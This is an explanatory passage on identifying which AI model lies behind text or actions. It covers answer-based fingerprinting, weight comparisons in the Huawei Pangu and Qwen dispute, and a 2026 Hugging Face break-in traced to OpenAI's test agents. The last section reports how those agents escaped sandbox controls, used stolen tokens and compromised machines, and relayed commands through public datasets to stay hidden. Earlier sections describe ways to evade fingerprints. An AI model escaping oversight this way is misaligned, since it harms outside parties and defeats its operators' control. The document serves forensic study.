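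They therefore set a different task, which was to decide whether two conversations came from the same model and instructions without having seen those instructions before. They used a cross-encoder, a neural network that processes the two transcripts together and returns a score. They trained it on 15 of the original system prompts and tested it on 8,400 pairs of conversations involving the other five. Both conversations in a pair covered the same topic and came from the same underlying model, so the network could not succeed only by detecting a change of subject or model.

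White and colleagues report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the chance that a pair of conversations from the same bot scores higher than a pair from different bots. Suppose three same-bot pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two different-bot pairs score 0.6 and 0.2. The same-bot pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

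With one conversation from each bot, the AUC was 0.768. It rose to 0.83 with five conversations and 0.943 with 50. Simply counting the words two conversations shared gave an AUC of 0.59.

An investigator can't tell from the AUC how many of the matches will be wrong. At one threshold the researchers report, using a single conversation from each bot identified 36.7% of the true matches and wrongly flagged 9.5% of the other pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 4. With fifty conversations, the figures were 76.1% and 7.3%, a ratio of about 10.

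Suppose an investigator compares one scam bot with 1,000 others, ten of which share its instructions. With 50 conversations from each, the classifier would flag about eight of the ten and 72 of the other 990, so only about one flag in ten would be right. But the investigator would then have only 80 bots to check for shared payment accounts or web domains, instead of 1,000. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because unrelated bots often run on different models, which are easier to tell apart.

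A true match does not prove that two bots have the same operator, because two gangs could buy the same ready-made prompt. Different prompts do not rule out a shared operator either, because one gang could write a separate prompt for each of its bots. Matching can group bots without identifying who runs them, and the groups are something like the clusters of related activity that Unit 42 records before it names an actor.

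White and colleagues also tried the method on five airlines' chatbots, which they had not built. They removed the airlines' names, altered the travel details and dropped the opening turn. The AUC was 0.867 with one conversation each and 0.927 with 50. This test was probably easier than the laboratory one, because different airlines may use different models and have different policies.

The other test used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96, but repeated messages had inflated it. After the researchers removed the repeats, the AUC was 0.81 according to the paper's results section, or 0.87 according to its introduction. A correct match meant the same account had taken part in both conversations, so the test did not show whether the method can connect two accounts that belong to one gang.

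### Fingerprints from one-word answers

One-word answers can be enough to identify a model if the investigator collects many of them. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models on OpenRouter to name a random number between 1 and 100. Language models choose some answers far more than others, and their favourites differ. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner used ten such tasks, including a random city, a favourite colour and a coin flip, and set each of them in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models did each task 30 times in each language, and the 326,047 answers cost $34.44 in total.

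Bruckner compares models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much a single answer reveals about which of two models gave it. The divergence is 0 when both models give every answer equally often, and 1 when they have no answers in common. If one model always answers 42 and the other answers 42 and 47 equally often, it is 0.31. Across all tasks, two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and two different models were 0.46 apart.

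To check a seller's claim, an investigator collects answers from the seller and from a trusted copy of the model, and accepts the claim if the distance between the two sets of answers is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more impostors but also rejects more honest sellers. With the threshold set so that the two errors were equally common, the error rate was 7.3% using all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% using only eight.

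Working out an unknown model's family is harder. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

The host also affects the fingerprint. Copies of the same model at two providers were typically 0.23 apart, more than sampling noise would explain. In 10 of 34 such comparisons, the copies were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. A failed check may therefore mean only that a provider has compressed the model to run it more cheaply, or set it up differently.

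In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models 96 everyday questions, such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", eight times each. Models tend to agree on the popular answers, so the unusual ones are the useful evidence. Most models might answer "lavender" when asked for a smell, but one that answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, is likely to do so again.

Parikh held back two of each model's eight answers for testing and used the other six as its profile. An unknown system's answers then earn each candidate a score:

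score = sum over the answers of log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer in its profile, N is how often it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. Suppose one candidate answered "petrichor" five times out of six, a second gave that answer zero times out of six, and V is 20. The fraction is 5.1/8, or 0.64, for the first candidate and 0.1/8, or 0.0125, for the second, so a single "petrichor" favours the first by 51 to 1. Without the added 0.1, a single answer missing from a candidate's profile would rule that candidate out.

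Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the answers are independent. Parikh found that many of the questions carry similar information, so the total score is better for ranking the candidates than for judging how certain the identification is.

| Questions, asked once each | Exact model correct | Family correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
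| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100% |

In a separate comparison of scoring rules on 66 of the questions, 40 answers identified the model 92% of the time with Parikh's score but only 65% of the time with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence did worse because one answer per question is too few to estimate how often a model gives each answer.

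Parikh also ran a blind test. Ten of the models answered through another provider, DeepInfra, under random code names, and the program recorded its guesses before anyone looked at the key. It named all ten correctly with all the questions and eight with the best 20. OpenRouter sometimes passes requests to DeepInfra, so some of the answers in the profiles may have come from the same servers, which makes the test a little less independent.

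### Checking what resellers sell

These methods can already be used to check whether a company is selling the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. They found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the services.

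Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three services and ran LLMmap on all 24. Eleven (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right one, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official version. The models that two of the services sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The model that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

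Only four of the 11 failures pointed to a different developer. In the other seven, the classifier chose another model from the same company, and in two of those it matched a "mini" model to the full-size version or to a larger model in the same line. These two may be classifier errors, because a reseller trying to save money has little reason to supply a larger model than the customer paid for.

To estimate how often LLMmap makes such errors, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three that secretly supplied another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. At the 3% rate, the 24 checks should produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the test covered only three pairs of models, and real resellers may add instructions or settings that the test services lacked.

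A match does not guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but averaged about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. They describe a fingerprint as support for a model's identity but not proof, and they do not infer that a reseller meant to deceive.

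Parikh's audit of OpenRouter found far fewer problems. Of 96 listings of open-weight models from different providers, 92 matched the advertised model. Unlike the shadow APIs, OpenRouter discloses where it sends requests. This may partly explain the difference, but the two audits also used different tests and covered different models.

The clearest mismatch was a listing for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 candidates. Parikh asked the model its name three times, and two of the answers were Gemma 4. Its token counts on three test messages also matched Gemma's exactly. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter then reproduced the counts from its own records, and the listing disappeared within days.

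In another mismatch, a listing for Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2. When Parikh turned off reasoning (the step-by-step working a model does before it answers) at other providers of K2.5, their answers also matched K2. The listing was therefore probably K2.5 with reasoning turned off rather than a substituted model. Two more mismatches remain unexplained, including one on the developer Mistral's own service.

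### Why certainty is out of reach

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, argue that output alone cannot identify a model with certainty except in a narrow case. They build on Mark Gold's 1967 theorem about learning languages from examples.

Gold defines a language as a set of strings, and a string as any sequence of symbols. A learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. The strings can come in any order, as long as every string in the language appears eventually. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes.

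Gold showed that this is sometimes impossible. Suppose one candidate language contains every string made up only of the letter x, and each of the others contains only such strings up to some maximum length, with one candidate for every length. Suppose also that the longest string the learner has seen so far has 50 letters. If the learner guesses that the maximum is 50, it will have to change its guess each time a longer string appears, and if there is no maximum it will never settle on an answer. If it guesses that there is no maximum, it may be wrong forever, because every string it sees will fit that guess.

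In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a language is learnable only if it has a "tell-tale" set, a finite collection of its strings that no smaller candidate language contains in full. The unlimited language has no such set, because any finite collection of its strings is also contained in some language with a limit.

Cebrian and colleagues treat all the texts a model can produce as its language. They argue that somebody could fine-tune a model to produce any finite collection of texts and nothing else. Whatever texts investigators have could therefore come from a narrow model that produces only those texts or from a general one that also produces many more.

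| What distinguishes the candidates | Unlimited candidates | Finite list |
|---|---|---|
| Which texts each can produce | Identification can be impossible | Identification is possible |
| How likely each text is | Identification can be impossible | Identification can be impossible |

The bottom-right result is the paper's own. It uses two models that can both produce every string of x's, but with different probabilities. Model 1 produces strings with an even number of letters half the time, and model 2 a sixth of the time. If an adversary presents each string once, from shortest to longest, the learner sees the same sequence whichever model is responsible, so it can't use the probabilities to tell them apart.

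That adversary is a very strong assumption. An investigator who questions a chatbot normally gets random samples of its answers, with common answers appearing more often than rare ones. Suppose one of the two models produces 20 random strings, ten of which have an even number of letters. Each even string is three times as probable under model 1, and each odd string is 0.6 times as probable. The likelihood ratio is then (3 × 0.6)^10, or about 357 to 1 in favour of model 1. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal the difference over time.

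They also describe unlimited data as the most favourable setting for an investigator, which is only partly right, because the theorem leaves out the frequencies that Bruckner and Parikh depend on. Frequencies matter because a capable model can produce almost any text if a user pushes it hard enough, so an investigator has to identify it by what it tends to produce.

The theorem therefore rules out a method guaranteed to work against every model and every selection of text, but it is consistent with 92.5% accuracy on a list of 94 models. It is more relevant to an investigator who has a single phishing email, can't ask for more text, and doesn't know how many other emails the sender wrote and threw away.

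Cebrian and colleagues also estimate how many models an investigator might have to consider. Using a Stanford catalogue of 359 models and 112 datasets, they counted the variants that could exist if people fine-tuned each open model on at most one dataset. The total passed 30,000 by 2025 and was doubling every six months. Many of these variants may never have existed, and an investigator need not treat them all as equally likely. But the number that do exist is much larger than the 94 on Parikh's list.

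### What makes a classifier name the wrong model

If the right model is not on Parikh's list, the method picks its nearest relative on the list, and Parikh has not tested a way to reject every candidate. For example, a classifier whose list included DeepSeek's models but not Xiaomi's could not have identified Xiaomi as Hunter Alpha's developer.

AdaptPrint can conclude that none of the listed candidates match. It also deals differently with system prompts, the hidden instructions that can change a model's answers so much that they no longer match its profile. Li and colleagues first ask the unknown system a question about its own subject. They then give the candidates the same question, ask them to continue the unknown system's answer, and ask follow-up questions based on that answer. They choose the candidate whose replies are most similar overall to the unknown system's. With 27 candidates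 and 18 system prompts, the right model came first 80.6% of the time and was in the top five 92.1% of the time. The best earlier method they tested put it first about 48% of the time.

Even a short instruction can make models harder to identify. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions twice each and identified them 98% of the time. Adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." reduced this to 89%, and telling the model that it was a friendly assistant called Ava reduced it to 86%. Asking each question four times raised accuracy with these instructions to 94% and 91%.

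Hidden instructions are a bigger problem for tests of whether two services are exactly the same. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to genuine copies of models and ran two such tests on their text, which wrongly rejected the copies 67% and 53% of the time. *AgentProv* instead offers an AI agent several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and records which it chooses. This test wrongly rejected genuine copies 7% of the time and told apart all 630 pairs of different models in the study. Tool choices are especially useful for identifying agents, because some services show an agent's actions but not the text it writes.

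Fine-tuning can hide a model's origin from these tests. *Beyond QA Matching* gave LLMmap 22 suspect models and a list of possible parents. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only five of them and in the top three for 11. Bruckner found that a model Nvidia had built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama's. But Cogito v2.1, which another company built from DeepSeek models, was still nearest to those models, and Wang and colleagues found that each of three fine-tuned Hermes models stayed closer to its own parent than to the other two. If the weights of the suspect model and its possible parent are both public, investigators can compare the weights directly instead.

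The software company Writer sells a model called Palmyra X5 as its own. Bruckner found it only 0.141 away from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B, about the same as the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers. Parikh, using different questions, found that each was the other's nearest neighbour. Writer has not named a base model for X5. The resemblance is strong evidence of some connection, but these tests don't show whether Writer built X5 on Qwen's weights or trained it on text that Qwen produced.

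Training one model on another's text is common, and it can make a classifier point to the wrong developer. DeepSeek trained small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the output of its R1 model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, these models chose tools in similar ways, whether they had started as Qwen or Llama.

An operator can also have a second model rewrite everything the first one produces. When White and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword every message, the AUC for linking two bots fell by 0.10, but using ten conversations from each bot brought it back up to 0.94. They take this as a sign that the network relies more on the content of a bot's messages than on their wording. Rewriting is probably a greater obstacle to naming the underlying model, because the final wording comes from the second model. White and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing defeated a method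 of that kind.

In tests with GPT-4.1-nano, the AUC for linking bots rose from 0.688 with the opening turn alone to 0.871 with three turns. Later parts of long conversations were less useful than the first six turns.

Most of these experiments tested systems whose operators weren't trying to defeat the test. Research on deliberate evasion has concentrated on a related problem, in which a developer tries to prove that someone else is running its model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, studied ten methods of proving this and found that a hostile host could completely defeat most of them while keeping the model useful to customers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reported better results for its own method. A host that knew the exact test could evade it completely, but one that knew only the general approach almost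 always failed.

Bruckner argues that everyday questions are hard to evade because an auditor can reword them endlessly, and a host that could imitate the right answers to all of them would practically have to run the real model. This is plausible for a seller who wants to pass as one particular model, but an operator who only wants to stay anonymous has an easier task because the answers don't have to match any particular model. Parikh's questions are public, and Parikh has not tested the method against a provider who prepared for them.

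## Pangu and Qwen: comparing the weights of two models

An investigator who has a model's files, whether from a public release, a leak or a seized machine, can examine the weights directly instead of relying on the model's answers. Investigators usually run these white-box tests to establish lineage, that is, whether one model's weights began as a copy of another's.

In July 2025 a test of this kind started a public dispute about a model from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. Huawei had released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, one of Alibaba's open-weight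 models. Everyone agreed that Huawei had published Pangu, but they disagreed about whether it was the only developer.

### How the accusers compared the models

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and training the result further. Their test uses the attention matrices. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer has four of these matrices (query, key, value and output), which are large grids of numbers that control how the model relates tokens to one another.

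The method calculates the standard deviation of the numbers in each layer's query matrix, which measures how widely those numbers spread around their average. Plotting the results from the first layer to the last gives a curve for each model. The method rescales the curves so that only their shapes matter and, if one model has fewer layers, stretches its curve to the length of the other. It then calculates the correlation between the two curves. A correlation of 1 means the shapes are identical, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The method repeats these steps for the other three matrices.

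The invented models below have five layers each.

| Spread of the query weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 0.98 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 0.20 |
| Model D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |

A's average is 4, so its layers differ from the average by −2, 0, −1, 1 and 2. B's average is 8, and its layers differ from it by −4, 0, −1, 2 and 3. Multiplying these differences layer by layer and adding the results gives 17. The squares of A's differences add up to 10 and those of B's to 30, so the correlation is

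17 / √(10 × 30) = 0.98

B's weights are about twice as spread out as A's, but the two curves have almost the same shape. One might expect this if B were a rescaled copy of A with some further training.

Yoon and colleagues report correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family fell between 0.4 and 0.9. The method also worked on models whose ancestry was already public. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost exactly the same curves as the original, and a Qwen model upcycled from a smaller one was still very similar to it.

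### Huawei's denial and the weak points of the test

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). According to The Decoder, the company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips.

TMTPost reports that the accusers had also found a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in the code Huawei released with the model. Huawei said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That is a reasonable explanation. A company can reuse the published code that runs a model without copying the weights, so the notice is weak evidence about where the weights came from.

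The accusers were also hard to identify. TMTPost describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, while the paper lists six names. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives. The paper is careless in places, giving the length of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another. But both models are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation without having to trust the accusers.

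The calculation also has weaknesses. Model D in the table has no connection with A, but their correlation is 0.90 because both curves rise from the first layer to the last. If a common design or training recipe makes the weights of many models spread out more in later layers, unrelated models could easily score highly. Dozens of layers provide less evidence than they seem to, because neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Yoon and colleagues assume this similarity when they stretch a shorter curve by filling in the gaps.

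The comparison also included few independent models. Of the 14 in the main list, nine are Qwen models, three are versions of Llama, and the other two are Pangu and OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. Twelve models make 66 pairs, but many pairs share a developer, so the comparison can't establish how often models from two unrelated companies would reach 0.927 by chance.

Yoon and colleagues partly answer the objection about shared design by repeating the comparison on the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately. Pangu again closely resembled Qwen2.5-14B, whereas another Qwen mixture-of-experts model differed from it substantially. Design conventions shared across Alibaba's models would not explain that pattern, but the comparison covered very few models.

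### A second test of the same weights

*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) used a different test, which unrelated models are much less likely to pass by coincidence. A model stores each token as a row of several thousand numbers, and each position in the row is called a channel. Models normally start training from random numbers, so a channel in one model has no particular counterpart in another. If Pangu began as a copy of Qwen, each of its channels should still correspond to one of Qwen's, even if somebody has shuffled them.

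Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that the two models' tokenizers share and calculated the rotation that best aligns one model's rows with the other's. This rotation should look random if the models are unrelated, but if they are related, it should mostly match each channel in one model with a single channel in the other. Zhang looked for the best set of matches and added their strengths to get a score, c. A perfect score would equal the number of channels, n, while an arbitrary set of matches between unrelated models would score close to 0.

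Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862. Zhang estimates the probability of such a score between unrelated models as at most about

p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of ways to match the channels, and it corrects for searching for the best match. With c at 3,862, the exponential term is about 10^−3,239,000, and n! offsets only a tiny part of that. Zhang reports a p-value below 10^−3,000,000.

Zhang calls the formula coarse, but even if its result were off by an enormous amount, coincidence would still be ruled out. However, the figure depends on the assumption that unrelated models have randomly oriented channels, and it is not the probability that Huawei is innocent.

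Zhang checked that assumption on models with separate origins and found no significant link between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Zhang also trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched even when trained on different data, but models that shared only their training data did not, so similar training data cannot explain the result for Pangu.

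The experiment leaves one innocent explanation, that Huawei and Alibaba happened to start from the same random numbers. This is very unlikely for two companies with different model designs and tokenizers.

A match doesn't show who copied whom, because the result is the same if the two models are swapped. Zhang infers the direction from release dates, since Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu. Comparing the weights also can't rule out that both models descend from a third, such as an earlier or unreleased version of Qwen.

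By late 2026 there was very strong evidence that the two sets of weights were related, which was hard to reconcile with Huawei's claim to have trained Pangu from scratch. Its claim about Ascend chips could still be true, because Huawei could have used them to continue training a copied model. Other open questions included who at Huawei knew and how much of Pangu's ability came from Qwen. The match also does not prove plagiarism, which Zhang defines as reusing weights without the acknowledgement that the original model's terms require. The earliest saved versions of Pangu would be good evidence of how training began, but Huawei holds them.

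### How white-box and black-box methods compare

*Intrinsic Fingerprint* relied on a handful of examples, but *SoK* (2025) tested its method and others more widely on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 versions of seven base models. Some versions are fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models, and others have different system prompts or settings. Each method had to decide, for 1,937 pairs of models, whether the suspect descended from the source.

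| Method | What it examines | AUC | Descendants found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues' method | Spread of the attention weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weight matrices | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal activity as the model reads text | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How the output responds to internal changes | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Answers to specially constructed prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% |
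| MET | Statistical differences between answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers to chosen questions | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Average meaning of the answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The first four methods are white-box and the rest are black-box. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a match from the accusers' method has a likelihood ratio of about 99, and one from LLMmap about 25. These results partly answer the complaint about too few comparison models. But the 149 versions come from only seven ancestors, so the benchmark provides limited evidence about chance resemblances between independently trained models. A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a blind search through thousands of models.

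LLMmap did much better in the test in its own paper, but LeaFBench is harder because the suspect model may have changed considerably since it was copied. Black-box methods did especially badly when the source was a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.71 for base models, but between 0.78 and 0.89 for instruction-trained models. *SoK* suggests that base models give more random answers, which makes patterns in their output harder to recognise.

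In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why a model's answers carry less information than its weights. Each unit of a neural network passes its result through a function that compresses it, which loses some information about the weights. They calculate that, for a single simplified unit, observing how the output changes when the input changes gives at least four times as much information about the weight as observing the output alone. Their black-box method therefore replaces words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measures how the answer shifts. It beat earlier black-box methods on LeaFBench, although the calculation for one unit does not guarantee the same advantage for a whole model.

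### What fingerprints survive

Further training barely affects the best white-box fingerprints. On LeaFBench, the accusers' method had an AUC of 0.981 for fine-tuned models and 1.000 for merged and compressed ones. The best black-box scores for the same three groups were 0.619, 0.670 and 0.743. The accusers' method did worst on descendants of TinyLlama, with an AUC of 0.877. TinyLlama was the smallest base model in the benchmark, with 1.1 billion weights. Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might be unreliable for models with fewer than a billion.

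A model's ancestry can also remain detectable after much longer training. Zhang's method linked Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba had made by training the older model much further.

Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, also leaves traces of the original. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the result. Zhang linked the two and worked out which of the larger model's layers had supplied each of the smaller model's 16. The match was weaker than for Pangu, with a p-value of 10^−6,918, and the feed-forward parts no longer matched significantly.

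Someone trying to hide a copy could defeat the accusers' method without training the model further. Doubling every number in a layer's query matrix and halving every number in its key matrix leaves the model's answers unchanged, because the two effects cancel out. If the owner of a stolen copy of model A does this in layer 1 and the reverse in layer 5, the query curve changes from 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 to 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, and its correlation with the original falls from 1 to 0. The near-perfect scores on LeaFBench don't show whether the method withstands this kind of evasion, because the benchmark's altered models came from ordinary public collections.

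Other fingerprints are harder to remove. *SELF* (2025) tested its method against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. When fine-tuning had significantly damaged the model, its fingerprint was still close to the original. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use ratios between quantities calculated from each weight matrix, so multiplying the whole matrix by two doesn't change them. Their measure was about 2.85 for both Llama 3.1 and a model others had trained from it, but clearly different for Llama 2. They also found that feed-forward weights separated independently trained models better than attention weights did, which makes Yoon and colleagues' additional feed-forward comparison more valuable.

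White-box tests could also resolve cases like Writer's Palmyra X5. Its weights should match Qwen's only if Writer started from Qwen's weights, not if Writer trained its own model on text generated by Qwen.

### From the model to whoever runs it

Suppose the police seize a server used for fraud and find that its model descends from Qwen2.5-14B. Anyone could have downloaded Qwen, so the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to identify the operator.

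Unpublished weights are more useful. If the model on the server is an exact copy of a private fine-tuned version found on a suspect's laptop, the two machines probably have some connection. But the suspect may have sold the file or had it stolen, so police would still need account records, payments or messages to establish who was running the server.

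## The Hugging Face break-in: an unknown AI agent traced to OpenAI

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The company had thousands of records of the agent's actions, but no weights to compare and no chatbot to question, because the victim of a break-in rarely gets to examine the intruder's model. The intruder turned out to be a large group of agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test. OpenAI did not know that they had attacked anyone, and the two companies discovered the connection only by comparing what each had found.

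### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. By then the company had collected records of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, brought in outside forensic specialists and told the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent but does not name anyone behind it.

The company had good reasons to think an agent was at work. The actions came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (computing environments sealed off from other systems), and the tools looked like software for security research. The pace was also hard for people to match by hand. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on 11 July alone, or more than five a minute all day. How the intruder handled failure is better evidence, because a person running a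 script could work that fast. The online commenter skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's description of an agent that switched channels when blocked, returned to earlier leads, and rebuilt its tools each time a sandbox started from scratch.

Identifying the model was harder. Hugging Face suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Neither was correct. Both involved a hostile outsider, whereas OpenAI had switched off its own models' safeguards to measure what they could do.

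Many of the records came from a machine outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a sandbox at Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and used it as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it retrieved some of the agent's logs from this base while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own platform's logs. The full reconstruction has about 17,600 actions, not many more than Hugging Face reported on 16 July. Hugging Face therefore probably had most of these logs when it said it did not know which model was responsible.

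The agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face recovered after reconstructing the key. Commercial AI models refused to help because the requests were full of attack commands, so the company ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

### Why the trail did not lead to OpenAI

The agents had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then reached Hugging Face mostly through other people's machines and accounts. Anyone who traced a connection back to the sandbox would have found its host, Modal, and the Modal customer who normally ran it, though neither had anything to do with the attack.

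OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes an arrangement that was even harder to trace. The agents wrote commands into a public dataset on Hugging Face's website. A program on a Hugging Face machine they had taken over checked the dataset every five seconds, carried out any new commands and posted the results there. In the network logs, this would have looked like a company machine using the company's own website. The agents also passed data through public sites for sharing text, files and screenshots, which carry plenty of innocent traffic.

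Account records were misleading too. The agents found 14 users' login tokens in a public dataset. A token works like a password, so Hugging Face's logs could easily have linked the agents' actions to those users. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into one account on each of four other services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the other two.

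The sandbox carried the name of CyberGym, a published cybersecurity benchmark. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had set up and named the sandbox. An investigator who trusted the name could have blamed the benchmark's developers for a machine they did not run.

Outsiders could see part of the operation as it happened. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-intelligence team retrieved 510 files from two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. The files included stolen data and the source code of the agents' tools. They are excellent evidence of how the agents worked, but source code often doesn't identify the person running it. The uploads also covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

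### From the first enquiry to the match

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. Either an uninvolved customer or an operator unaware of what its agents had done would ask this, so the enquiry gave Hugging Face no reason to suspect OpenAI or to rule it out.

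OpenAI received an internal security alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Staff connected the alert to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and began shutting it down within six hours. They had no reason yet to connect the alert to Hugging Face.

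On 20 July, they found that the agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage service, which the report calls Organization 1. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and learned that the company had already replaced two while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server.

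OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It confirmed this to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

The delay could have been much longer, because the alert on 19 July concerned a different attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might never have opened the storage account or asked about the credentials.

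### How strong the matches were

OpenAI's report is cautious about the credentials, concluding only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. That is sensible, because Hugging Face had also begun to replace other secrets as a precaution. Suppose the two cases were unrelated and Hugging Face had replaced 5% of all its credentials. The chance that it had replaced both of two random ones would be

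0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If the cases were the same, the chance would be close to 100%, so the likelihood ratio would be about 400. But if Hugging Face had already replaced half of its credentials, the chance of a coincidence would be 25% and the ratio only 4. The ratio would also fall if OpenAI had asked about many credentials, since two of them might have been replacements by chance. OpenAI does not say how many it asked about.

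The match is stronger if Hugging Face knew that its intruder had taken those particular credentials, as OpenAI's report indicates. Its strength also depends on where the agents got them. A key kept only inside Hugging Face's systems would almost certainly have come from the break-in, whereas anyone can copy a token from a public dataset.

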